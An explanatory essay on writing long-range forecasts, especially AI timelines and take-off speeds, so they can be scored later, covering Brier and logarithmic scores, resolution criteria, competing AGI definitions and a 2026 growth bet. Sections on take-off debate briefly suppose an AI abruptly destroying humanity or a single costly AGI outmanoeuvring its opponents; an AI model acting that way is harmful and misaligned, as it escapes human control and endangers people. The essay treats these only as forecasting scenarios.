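# Recording Long-Range Judgements So That They Can Be Scored Later

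## What makes a judgement untestable now and what a record must hold

A long-range judgement is a statement about the future that nobody can check until years later. Planners, investors and governments routinely act on such judgements, but few people go back to see how they turned out. Often they could not, because the original wording was too vague to compare with the facts. Others can score a judgement later only if its author writes it down in a suitable form at the start. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are a pressing case, because people already use them to argue for drastic policies.

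One common kind of AI forecast is a timeline, which estimates when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. It calls such a system "top-expert-dominating AI". In December 2026 nobody can yet call the forecast right or wrong, because such AI has not arrived but still could before 1 January 2028.

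The other sort concerns take-off speed, which is how long AI takes to go from one stated level to a much higher one. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) describes the classic version as running from AGI to superintelligence. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that. Suppose someone says that this step will take less than a year. To check the claim, an observer needs the dates of both events, but people disagree even on whether AGI has already arrived. Cotra, writing in February 2026, mentions timelines to AGI of ten years, five years and "negative two months". If two observers start the clock six months apart, they can reach opposite verdicts on "less than a year". The question is still worth settling. Cotra suspects that much of the remaining disagreement about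 the danger from AI comes down to take-off speed.

### Distant dates, vague words and missing outcomes

Three different obstacles can stop a judgement from being testable, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a judgement is untestable now only because its date is far off. If the claim is clear, the forecaster just needs time and somebody who will keep the record and check it on that date.

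Waiting does not make a judgement testable if its central concept is vague. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted AI take-offs by length: a slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, quotes this scheme and adds that the criteria for a take-off having occurred at all are generally ambiguous. Nobody has defined when a take-off starts or ends, so an observer with complete knowledge of the next fifty years could still be unable to say which label was correct. The categories also leave gaps, since a take-off of three weeks is neither fast nor moderate.

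In the remaining case, nobody will ever see the outcome. This often happens with conditional forecasts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear whether its timelines described what would really happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Some of its forecasters had assumed one, while the group's published notes implied the other. It settled on forecasts that hold only if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That is a sensible choice, but if governments or companies do slow the work, nobody will ever observe when the forecast events would have happened without the slowdown.

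A milder version of this problem arises when the event happens but outsiders cannot inspect it. In early November 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. The model's apparent miss is hard to confirm, because METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, and because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report as proprietary. Anyone who scores that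 probability therefore has to take the outcome largely on trust.

Most real forecasts have more than one of these problems. The November timeline's date is only a year away, but "all white-collar work" needs a test, and a deliberate slowdown would make the forecast impossible to score.

### Probabilities and their scores

A forecaster who says that something "may well happen by 2030" cannot be wrong. A probability forecast replaces such phrases with a number. One probability is enough for an event that either happens or does not. When there are many possible outcomes, such as a range of arrival dates, the forecaster spreads probability over all of them.

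Someone must later decide what happened, using rules fixed in advance. This step is called resolution, and the resolution criteria are the written rules and the data sources they rely on. Statisticians also use "resolution" to mean a forecaster's ability to separate events that happen from events that do not, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls discrimination.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. In an example from the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a calibrated forecaster who announces a 90% chance of snow on many days will see snow on 90% of them. Real forecasters often fall short of this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the United States Weather Bureau. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.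 Rain became more frequent as their stated probabilities rose, so they had some idea of when it was likelier, but those probabilities were much too extreme.

Glenn Brier's paper is also the origin of the commonest score for probabilities. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

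$$(q - y)^2$$

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 0.35 to 0.65 for the probability that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Suppose one forecaster says 0.65 and another says 0.35. If the AI arrives in time, the first scores $(0.65-1)^2 = 0.1225$ and the second scores $(0.35-1)^2 = 0.4225$. If it does not, they swap scores. A third forecaster who says 0.5 gets 0.25 either way. A single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because even if 0.65 is exactly right, the first forecaster will get the worse score about one time in three. An average over many questions is better evidence.

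Why square the gap? Suppose a forecaster believes that the event has probability $p$ but is free to announce any number $q$. The score they expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster's announcement does not affect the term $p(1-p)$, which reflects how uncertain they think the event is. The other term is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Someone who believes 0.65 and announces it expects a score of 0.2275. Exaggerating to 0.9 worsens their expected score to 0.29.

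Scoring by the plain, unsquared gap fails badly because anyone who thinks an event more likely than not does best to claim that it is sure to happen. With a belief of 0.65, an honest announcement gives an expected gap of 0.455, while an announcement of complete certainty gives 0.35. The resulting record of ones and zeros would not show how confident anybody was.

A rule for scoring probabilities is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. Brier wanted such a rule because weather forecasters under the older systems often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather, which tempted them into "hedging" or "playing the system". Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper scoring rules encourage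 forecasters to be honest and to make careful assessments.

There are many proper scoring rules. For yes-or-no questions, the main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who called an event impossible therefore gets an infinitely bad score if it occurs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. They also point out that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. It is therefore safer to name the rule at the start, because someone who chooses it after the outcomes are known can sometimes choose the winner. Forecasts of dates need an extension of these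 scores and a way to handle events that have not happened yet.

A score also needs to be compared with the score of a baseline, which is a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues". In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, the average score was 0.095, converted to a 0-to-1 scale from his original 0-to-2 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone with no skill at telling one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, for a score of 0.21. The real forecasts had less than half that error. But the 30% figure could be known only afterwards. A forecaster relying on past climate might have said 20% each time and scored 0.22. The difference between the two baseline scores is small for rain, which has long records, but could be large for a new technology. This is a reason to record the baseline on the same day as the forecast.

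### Why old forecasts taught so little

All these methods existed well before most of today's long-range forecasts, but *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found it difficult to learn much of value from old forecasts, such as those of the 1960s and 1970s, about how far ahead people can see. The review covered forecasts of ten years or more and was for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know how much weight such forecasts deserve. Luke Muehlhauser looked for systematic studies of old forecasts and considered scoring some collections directly. He decided that this would probably not be worth the effort, and commissioned a new study from researchers who had already done similar work.

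That finding is about the evidence, and it leaves open whether long-range forecasting works. Some old forecasts look prescient and others look embarrassing, so people on either side can cite examples. Muehlhauser gave seven reasons why the past exercises cannot settle the question.

Imprecise wording is the first thing that makes a judgement untestable. A 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be tested, because it names a quantity, a level and a year. The measured level in 2000 was about 370, so the forecast was wrong, though not by much. A 1964 forecast also gave dates, predicting that a central data storage facility "with wide access for general or specialized information retrieval" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but it left unclear whether wide access meant access for thousands of people, millions or billions.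 Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s onwards, so each reading puts the event in a different decade. Another 1964 forecast promised "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. People who forecast AGI today face much the same question. A vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading gives the same answer, but the forecaster cannot count on that.

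Even a precise claim may lack data to check it against. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser found two sources for the actual number, but the two disagreed substantially, and one counted people aged 15 and over. A 1980 forecast put the number of cities with more than a million inhabitants in 2000 at 400, but the sources for that gave figures only for other years. A government office may also stop measuring something before a forecast about it falls due.

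The third reason is that most forecasters gave no probabilities. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly calibrated if they gave each one 90%. Words such as "likely" are not an adequate substitute, because readers take them to mean very different numbers. The fourth reason is that the exercises usually allowed no comparison with a baseline, so nobody can tell how hard the questions were. Forecasters can look impressive by predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years, or by giving 50% to each toss of a fair coin. Tetlock's studies of political experts avoided this problem by offering fixed answers that covered every possibility without overlap, such as whether a state's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing gets that question right one time in three, which provides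 a baseline for the experts' accuracy.

Incentives were also weak. Many exercises apparently had no concrete plan to check the forecasts at any particular time. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, neither the original teams nor their funders ever checked even the most prominent ones. This undercuts the algebra above, because a proper scoring rule makes honesty the best policy only for people who expect a score and care about it. Some of the studies that did plan a check chose an improper scoring rule.

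The last two reasons are more fundamental. Studies that found one forecasting method beat another were seldom designed to show why, for instance by assigning methods to forecasters at random. It is also hard to know how far any result applies to other forecasts. Tetlock's questions were carefully written, whereas Open Philanthropy's staff wrote theirs quickly while filling in a grant template, often about things with no past frequency on which to base an estimate.

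The commissioned study treated every old forecast as a claim that some event would first occur in roughly a certain year, according to the notes that Open Philanthropy published with the review. This allowed a definition of "approximately correct" but gave odd verdicts in many cases, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results. Someone who scores a forecast decades later has to guess what the forecaster meant, and the guess can decide the score.

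### The fields of a record

Five of the seven reasons describe things that the forecasters could have written down or arranged at the time with modest effort. The problem of causes is different, because only a well-designed experiment can show that one method works better than another. Still, if forecasters note the evidence and method behind each number, readers can later see which kind of reasoning went with which kind of error. The same notes help with relevance, because readers can use them to judge how closely the old case resembles a new one.

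For these reasons, a record needs seven fields. The table gives provisional entries for a forecaster at the top of the November range, and the following sections cover each field in turn.

| Field | What the forecaster enters | Provisional entry for the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The event, the meaning of each doubtful term, and any condition | AI that can automate all white-collar work exists before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development; "all" and "slows" still need tests |
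| Source of the outcome | The data or the judges that will settle the question, and a substitute if they disappear | A panel of named judges, since no statistical office measures this |
| Probability | One number for each forecaster | 0.65 |
| Baseline | A simple forecast of the same event, made on the same day | The probability that follows if recent trends merely continue |
| Date | The day of writing and the day of resolution | 10 November 2026; 1 January 2028 |
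| Reasons | The main evidence and the method | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, with several trend extrapolations |
| Person responsible for checking | A name, a deputy, and the scoring rule they will apply | Someone other than the forecaster, using the Brier score |

The entry for probability is a single number because the formula can't use a range. A group that publishes "35–65%" has to keep each member's figure so that the members can be scored later. Choosing the baseline takes more thought. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends alongside their full model, but for a different milestone, AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. One trend, an exponential curve fitted to staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, put that milestone in mid-2028. A simple curve like this would be a fair baseline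 for the full model, as long as both forecasts concern the same event.

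## Turning a vague expectation into a claim that can be settled

Writing the exact claim takes more work than filling in any other field of the record. Operationalising an expectation means replacing it with a claim that somebody can check, and the hard part is noticing how many readings the original sentence allows. Even a question that sounds clear, such as "Will Waymo expand to London?", can have several. According to FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger in a driverless Waymo, and these would come months apart.

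Vague wording also makes it easier for forecasters to excuse a miss. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe two such excuses, that the event almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Forecasters can guard against the first by stating a threshold and the second by stating a date.

### Seven things to write down

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a wager that the American economy would still be normal three years later. "Normal" is too vague to check, so deBoer set specific conditions, which are listed on the prediction market site Manifold. On 14 February 2029, among other things, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 must be in the labour force, and no Bureau of Labor Statistics occupational category may have lost half its jobs. DeBoer loses if any condition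 fails. These terms allowed Manifold's traders to estimate his chance of winning, which they put at 61% at one point.

The wager shows most of what a claim needs:

1. A quantity that somebody counts or measures, with its unit. DeBoer swapped "normal" for several of these.
2. A threshold. DeBoer set his far from present values, so that an ordinary recession would not decide the wager.
3. A data source. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend figures that a reliable body publishes regularly. The author should also decide whether the forecast is about the source or about the truth. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* contrasts two cases. If the question is when the World Health Organization will announce the end of a pandemic, the announcement is the event. If it is whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA, NASA is only the thermometer,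 and another one would do.
4. A calendar date. A reader who finds "in the next 100 years" a decade later has to work out when the clock started.
5. Rules for edge cases. "Occupational category" needs one, because the BLS sorts jobs into about two dozen broad groups and also into hundreds of narrow occupations. A tiny occupation can lose half its jobs for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.
6. A fallback in case the source disappears or changes its method.
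7. Any condition on which the claim depends, and what becomes of the forecast if the condition fails. The usual answer is that the forecast is void.

The conditions attached to a forecast cause the most trouble. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "all else equal" never holds outside a laboratory, so a forecast with that proviso can never fail. A usable condition names something observable, such as a law or a treaty. The AI Futures Project's condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible would need to be restated in observable terms. The listed terms of deBoer's wager contain no condition about causes, so he would lose the bet if a war pushed unemployment to 20%, even if AI played no part. A clause limited to unemployment "caused by AI" may seem fairer, but it would require somebody to establish why millions of people lost their jobs.

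The Metaculus checklist also warns against claims that depend on whether a particular person or group will say certain words. "When will the losing candidate concede?" is a bad question because a politician under pressure will use softened phrases, and readers will then argue over whether they count as a concession. Metaculus also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, and staff in 2040 will be no more willing to spend longer than that.

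### The clairvoyance test

The clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to Tetlock, is a useful check on the finished wording. A claim passes if someone who could see the whole future, including every document and measurement, could answer yes or no without having to guess or ask what the author meant.

The question "Will the US decline as a world power?" is too vague to settle, because even a clairvoyant who could see everything that happens to the country wouldn't know which events count as decline. Metaculus suggests narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's ranking of economies before 2050, and whether the dollar will lose its position as the leading reserve currency. None of these events alone amounts to decline, but anyone who expects decline should expect several of them to happen.

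The November timeline, in which AI is able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, fails the clairvoyant test because of the word "able". On 31 December 2027 the clairvoyant can see which jobs AI is doing, but not whether it could do the rest if employers reorganised their offices, because that reorganisation hasn't happened. For the claim to pass, the author would have to replace "able" with something observable, such as the results of a trial in which AI attempts 200 office tasks, drawn at random from a list fixed today, and assessors grade the work without knowing who did it.

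Such a trial is clear, but it no longer tests quite the original claim, because an AI might pass on isolated tasks and still be useless in a real office. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a forecasting question can fail to capture the uncertainty its author cared about. The clairvoyance test does not catch these problems, so the author has to check separately whether the claim could come true, or fail, for reasons that have no bearing on the original expectation.

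### Four definitions of a single arrival

People who give timelines for "AGI" often have different events in mind. Metaculus has a much-quoted question on the date of the first general AI system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same criteria. In its survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked about "high-level machine intelligence". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the date of an "automated coder". Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI in terms of economic growth.

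| Definition | What has to happen | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: first general AI system | One unified system passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car, averages 90% on a large set of exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | A demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a committee's vote |
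| AI Impacts survey: high-level machine intelligence | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | No procedure, since the survey only collected forecasts |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | The leading AI company would rather keep the AI for coding than its human software engineers | The company's own preference, which outsiders have to infer |
| Cotra: transformative AI | Software makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people use it wherever it is profitable | Output statistics, plus a judgement about uses that nobody has tried |

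In the Turing test, human judges talk with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. In the Metaculus version, the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine.

Suppose a program could do any desk job as well as a professional, for months at a stretch, but could not control a robot. It would qualify as an automated coder. It would fail the Metaculus criteria because it couldn't build the car, and it would not count as high-level machine intelligence because "every task" includes physical work such as plumbing. Whether it met Cotra's definition would depend on whether desk work alone could raise world growth from about 3% a year to 30%.

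A different system might chat convincingly for two hours, pass the exams, solve the programming problems and build the car, yet lose track of any project that lasts longer than a day. It would meet the Metaculus definition but none of the others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the Metaculus definition is too strict because it includes robotics, which lags behind other abilities, and too loose because it leaves out long projects and original scientific insight.

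Cotra's definition doesn't require general intelligence. A collection of specialised programs for designing drugs, chips and factories could meet it without being able to hold a conversation. The definition also fails the clairvoyance test if companies ignore profitable uses of the software or governments forbid them, because somebody must then estimate how fast the economy would have grown otherwise.

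Small differences in wording can move forecasts by decades. 80,000 Hours reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks. When asked about automating all occupations, they gave only a 20% chance by 2079, although an occupation is made up of tasks. 80,000 Hours also paraphrases the survey's definition as "better or more cheaply", whereas the questionnaire had "better and more cheaply". A machine that does a job badly for a hundredth of the price would meet only the paraphrased definition.

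In February 2026 the Metaculus forecasters put even odds on their general AI system arriving by 2033. Comparing that date with the survey's 2047 shows very little about which group is more optimistic, because they were forecasting different events at different times.

Long criteria do not guarantee a clear resolution. The Metaculus question fits poorly with two of the site's own rules. The checklist advises against relying on anyone's statements, but a "confident credible statement" from the developers would be enough to settle this question. Under the guidelines, question authors should have no power over resolution, but the committee here consists of the author and two experts whom the author picks. The question includes both routes because a complete public demonstration may never take place, since a company with a system that could pass might see no reason to have it build a model Ferrari.

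### Christiano's doubling test

Take-off speed is harder to define precisely than a timeline. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring it by world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. He defined a take-off as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, and so on.

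A doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19% a year. The table shows two invented paths. Both start from an output of 100 after a long period of 3% growth, and both reach their first one-year doubling in year 5.

| Year | Growth, slow take-off | Output | Growth, fast take-off | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 20% | 132 | 5% | 108 |
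| 3 | 30% | 172 | 10% | 119 |
| 4 | 40% | 240 | 30% | 155 |
| 5 | 100% | 480 | 100% | 309 |

On the slow path, output has grown 2.4-fold by the end of year 4, so the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins. On the fast path, output has risen by only 55% by then, and the test fails. Growth on the fast path still rises every year, passing through 10% and 30%, so people living through it would have some warning. Christiano uses "slow" to mean that the world becomes very strange several years before even more extreme changes arrive.

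The rule also applies to the past. Daniel Kokotajlo, working for AI Impacts, looked for periods in which output doubled without having earlier doubled within a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though the records for that period are sparse. If those estimates are right, a fast take-off would be the first such jump in about five thousand years, which gives forecasters a rough baseline.

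For use in a record, the test still needs a few of the seven parts. It has no final date and no named statistical series, and estimates of world output differ. It also leaves open what to do if output never doubles in a single year. If growth rose to 20% a year and stayed there, output would double within four years, but there would be no one-year doubling for that to precede. A forecaster could fix these gaps by writing: "By 31 December 2045, the World Bank's series for real world output will show a doubling over four calendar years, and no doubling over one calendar year that began before those four were complete."

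### Intervals between levels of capability

Economic output reflects AI only after people put it to work. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered measuring take-off as the time it takes for annual economic growth to rise from 5% to 30%. That would be easy to observe, but he saw that capabilities could explode while bottlenecks delayed the effect on output. He therefore defined take-off by what AI could do, starting when it could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ending when it could readily automate all of them.

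In that measure, a cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes some of a plumber's work. Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does the task.

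Davidson admits the starting point is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% would be too low, because one or two successes such as automated driving could reach it, and 50% too high, because AI would already be transforming the economy by then. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so the 20% level corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year.

Davidson's median for the whole interval was three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. Counting only the tasks involved in AI software and hardware research, his median was five years. He also thought that the step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year. So whether he expected take-off to last less than a year depends on which interval "take-off" refers to.

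Other forecasters measure take-off from different starting points. A note from METR (2026) treats it as the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project predicts dates for the automated coder and for superintelligence, which it describes as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a reader can calculate the interval between them. Because the automated coder is an earlier milestone than the superhuman researcher, this interval is longer than METR's for the same course of events.

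All these intervals avoid the delay between invention and economic effect, but they are harder to observe. No statistical office publishes the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. Davidson lists further weaknesses: the set of tasks in the economy changes, partly because of AI, and the measure doesn't specify how much the AI may cost. "Could readily" also raises the same difficulty as "able" in the November timeline. An author can reduce these problems by fixing a list of tasks and a maximum price on the day of the forecast. Ending the interval at 95% would also help, because otherwise a single task that is hard to automate could postpone the end of take-off indefinitely.

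One practical advantage of interval claims is that two people who will never agree on when AGI will come can still settle a disagreement about what happens next fairly quickly, provided they agree on when the starting event occurred. A claim of "less than a year" becomes false exactly one year after that event if the end point hasn't arrived.

### The dispute over output

The debate over whether to measure take-off speed by economic output or AI capability has become a debate about the purpose of measuring it. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises an arithmetical objection to using output. It divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts tiny and grows quickly, it can expand for years without visibly affecting the total. By the time it does, it is close to taking over the whole economy. AI progress would have been gradual, but the take-off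 would count as fast under Christiano's test.

A long reply beneath the post, evidently by Christiano himself, shows when this happens. Suppose that AI can substitute perfectly for people, so that total output is simply human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1 and hold it constant, and let AI output $A$ grow $g$-fold each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

$$1 + gA = 2(1 + A)$$
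$$A = \frac{1}{g-2}$$

If AI output triples each year, $A$ is 1 when the one-year doubling begins, and total output is 2. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and total output was 1.01. The economy has therefore grown 1.98-fold over those four years, and almost any growth in human output would take it past 2-fold, so the take-off just about counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year instead, the one-year doubling begins when $A$ is 0.5. Total output has then grown only 1.5-fold in the previous four years, so the take-off is clearly fast.

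So in this simple model the objection holds if AI output more than triples each year, and fails otherwise. Christiano thought at the time that it was growing faster than that. He raised his probability of a fast take-off, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it on paths close to the boundary. He expected the economy to accelerate more slowly than in the model, partly because people and machines together usually produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, and partly because building computers takes time. But AI systems may work mostly on AI research, where they would speed up their own progress long before they mattered to the wider economy.

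He also conceded that some reasonable ways of valuing AI research would probably make the take-off count as fast and others would make it count as slow. This is a serious problem for anyone using the test in a record, because a forecaster who doesn't name the valuation method in advance could later choose between verdicts.

*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, also by Kokotajlo, raises a more basic objection. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and this could come years before growth rises. To accelerate the world economy, companies must build factories and displace established competitors, and AI labour must become cheaper than human labour. But a political faction might need only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day. As a historical parallel, he notes that European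 powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850.

Kokotajlo also describes futures in which the doubling test gives the wrong answer. In one, profitable AI products alarm everyone and small failures give plenty of warning, but deployment takes years. Growth then leaps from 3% to 300% a year, which counts as fast under the test even though people had years to prepare. In another, a government builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This counts as slow, although the decisive events were over almost at once.

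His alternative is to call a take-off slow to the extent that five things are true of the period before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, AI systems are diverse, people are alarmed, many groups share in the progress, and the world is already changing in strange ways. He accepts that this definition has no precise resolution criteria, but argues that it is better to start from what matters and make it precise later. A defender of the output measure can reply that nobody has yet made it precise, so two people could live through the same decade and disagree on all five.

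Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, rejects the assumption behind the test. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that he mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI abruptly destroys humanity. He thinks regulation and habit keep most inventions from affecting output. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when the delay comes from approval. Output would therefore stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to get around these obstacles.

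Even so, Yudkowsky was willing to argue on Christiano's terms and predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system counts as a one-year doubling. The test therefore separates their views, but unevenly. A four-year doubling would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, and people would be alive to observe it. If he is right, growth figures will look ordinary until nobody is left to score the forecast. Years without a surge in growth fit his view, but they also fit Christiano's as long as powerful AI is still some way off.

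Output is also an imperfect measure of prosperity. Statisticians calculate real growth, which excludes price changes, roughly by averaging the growth of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Philip Trammell shows how this can mislead when new goods appear. Suppose that people consume only food, and that food output grows by 3% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, which takes up half of all spending and whose output grows by 1% a year. Measured growth drops to 2%, although people are better off. Trammell argues that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion of prosperity without an explosion of output, or the reverse.

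One partial remedy is to name two quantities. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* quotes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether AGI will supercharge growth by 2043. Barnett wins if either real world output or the world's energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. Energy consumption needs no correction for prices, and an industrial explosion would be hard to miss in the energy figures, though a takeover by a single expensive AI would not show up there.

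A sensible forecaster records an output claim and a capability interval separately, with a probability for each. Output is a good measure for forecasts about wages, taxes and investment, and its data come from people with no stake in the argument. The capability interval is closer to what Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky fear. If a forecaster records only one, readers will later use it as evidence about the other.

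### The growth bet of August 2026

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) contains a claim about economic output that is worded with unusual care. On 15 and 16 August 2026, five people agreed on the social network X to bet on whether AI would soon cause explosive growth in the United States. The economist Benjamin Moll hosts the terms on his website. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. Moll staked $40,000 against MacAskill, and Andrew Ho staked $100,000 against each of the other two. The terms name each pair, so it is clear who would owe whom.

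At the bet's odds of four to one, someone who bets on fast growth and thinks its probability is $p$ expects to gain $4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1$ for each dollar staked, which is positive only if $p$ is above 20%. The bet therefore suggests that MacAskill's probability is above 20% and Moll's is below it, but we can't tell from it whether MacAskill's is 25% or 90%. Scoring their judgement would also require each bettor's actual probability.

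Fast growth wins if real output per person in any quarter, up to the last quarter of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. Writing $y_Q$ for output per person in quarter $Q$, the condition is

$$\frac{y_Q}{\max_{s \le Q-4} y_s} \ge 1.15$$

The denominator is the highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier. Without this clause, the two sides could have disputed whether a recovery from a recession counted. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and then climbed back to 98 within a year, it would have grown by 15.3% without the country becoming richer than it was before the fall. It would still be 2% below the old peak, so under this clause the bet would continue.

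The figures come from a named table of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which removes inflation with its own price index for total output. Specifying this index prevents a dispute over how to adjust for inflation, since consumer prices and the prices of everything the country produces can rise at different rates. The bettors use consumer prices only to adjust the payments, so that a winner in 2034 receives the equivalent of August 2026 dollars.

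Another clause limits "per capita" to human beings, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. Counting a hundred million AI workers as residents would cut output per person by roughly a quarter and could decide the bet. MacAskill posted about this clause on 15 August, the day after Moll's original proposal. Negotiating with an opponent is a good way to find such edge cases, because each side looks for ways it could lose unfairly.

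The timing rules prevent the bettors from reopening the result. The side betting on fast growth wins as soon as any BEA release shows a qualifying quarter, even if that happens in 2030. If none has appeared by the time the BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, the other side wins. Because the BEA revises its figures, a result between 14.5% and 15.5% doesn't settle the bet until the third estimate for that quarter is published. Revisions after settlement don't change the outcome.

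A single threshold still discards a lot of information. If output per person grew by 14% every year for seven years, it would reach two and a half times its starting level, and Moll's side would win even though such growth would astonish Moll. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and say that even this would be massive. A win for Moll also wouldn't be evidence that AI had stalled, because they believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but that slow adoption, weak demand and jobs that resist automation will hold growth back.

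The bet has no condition about policy. If the government halts AI development in 2028, the no-fast-growth side wins, whatever AI might otherwise have done. The bettors also didn't put any money in escrow, so payment depends on their reputations.

Anyone recording a bet needs to say which version they mean, because copies and later reports can differ from the original. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprinted the August terms, which gives future readers a second copy to check. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gave the same threshold and odds but put Moll's possible loss at $80,000 and listed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson as participants. Others may have joined by then, but the August document mentions neither Patel nor Hanson.

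The fallback clause is the weakest. If the BEA abandons its series or the result is ambiguous, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors left the choice of arbiter for later. By then each side may know which candidates favour it, and with up to $240,000 at stake, both will have a strong incentive to disagree over the choice. They could have avoided this in August 2026 by naming an arbiter and a deputy.

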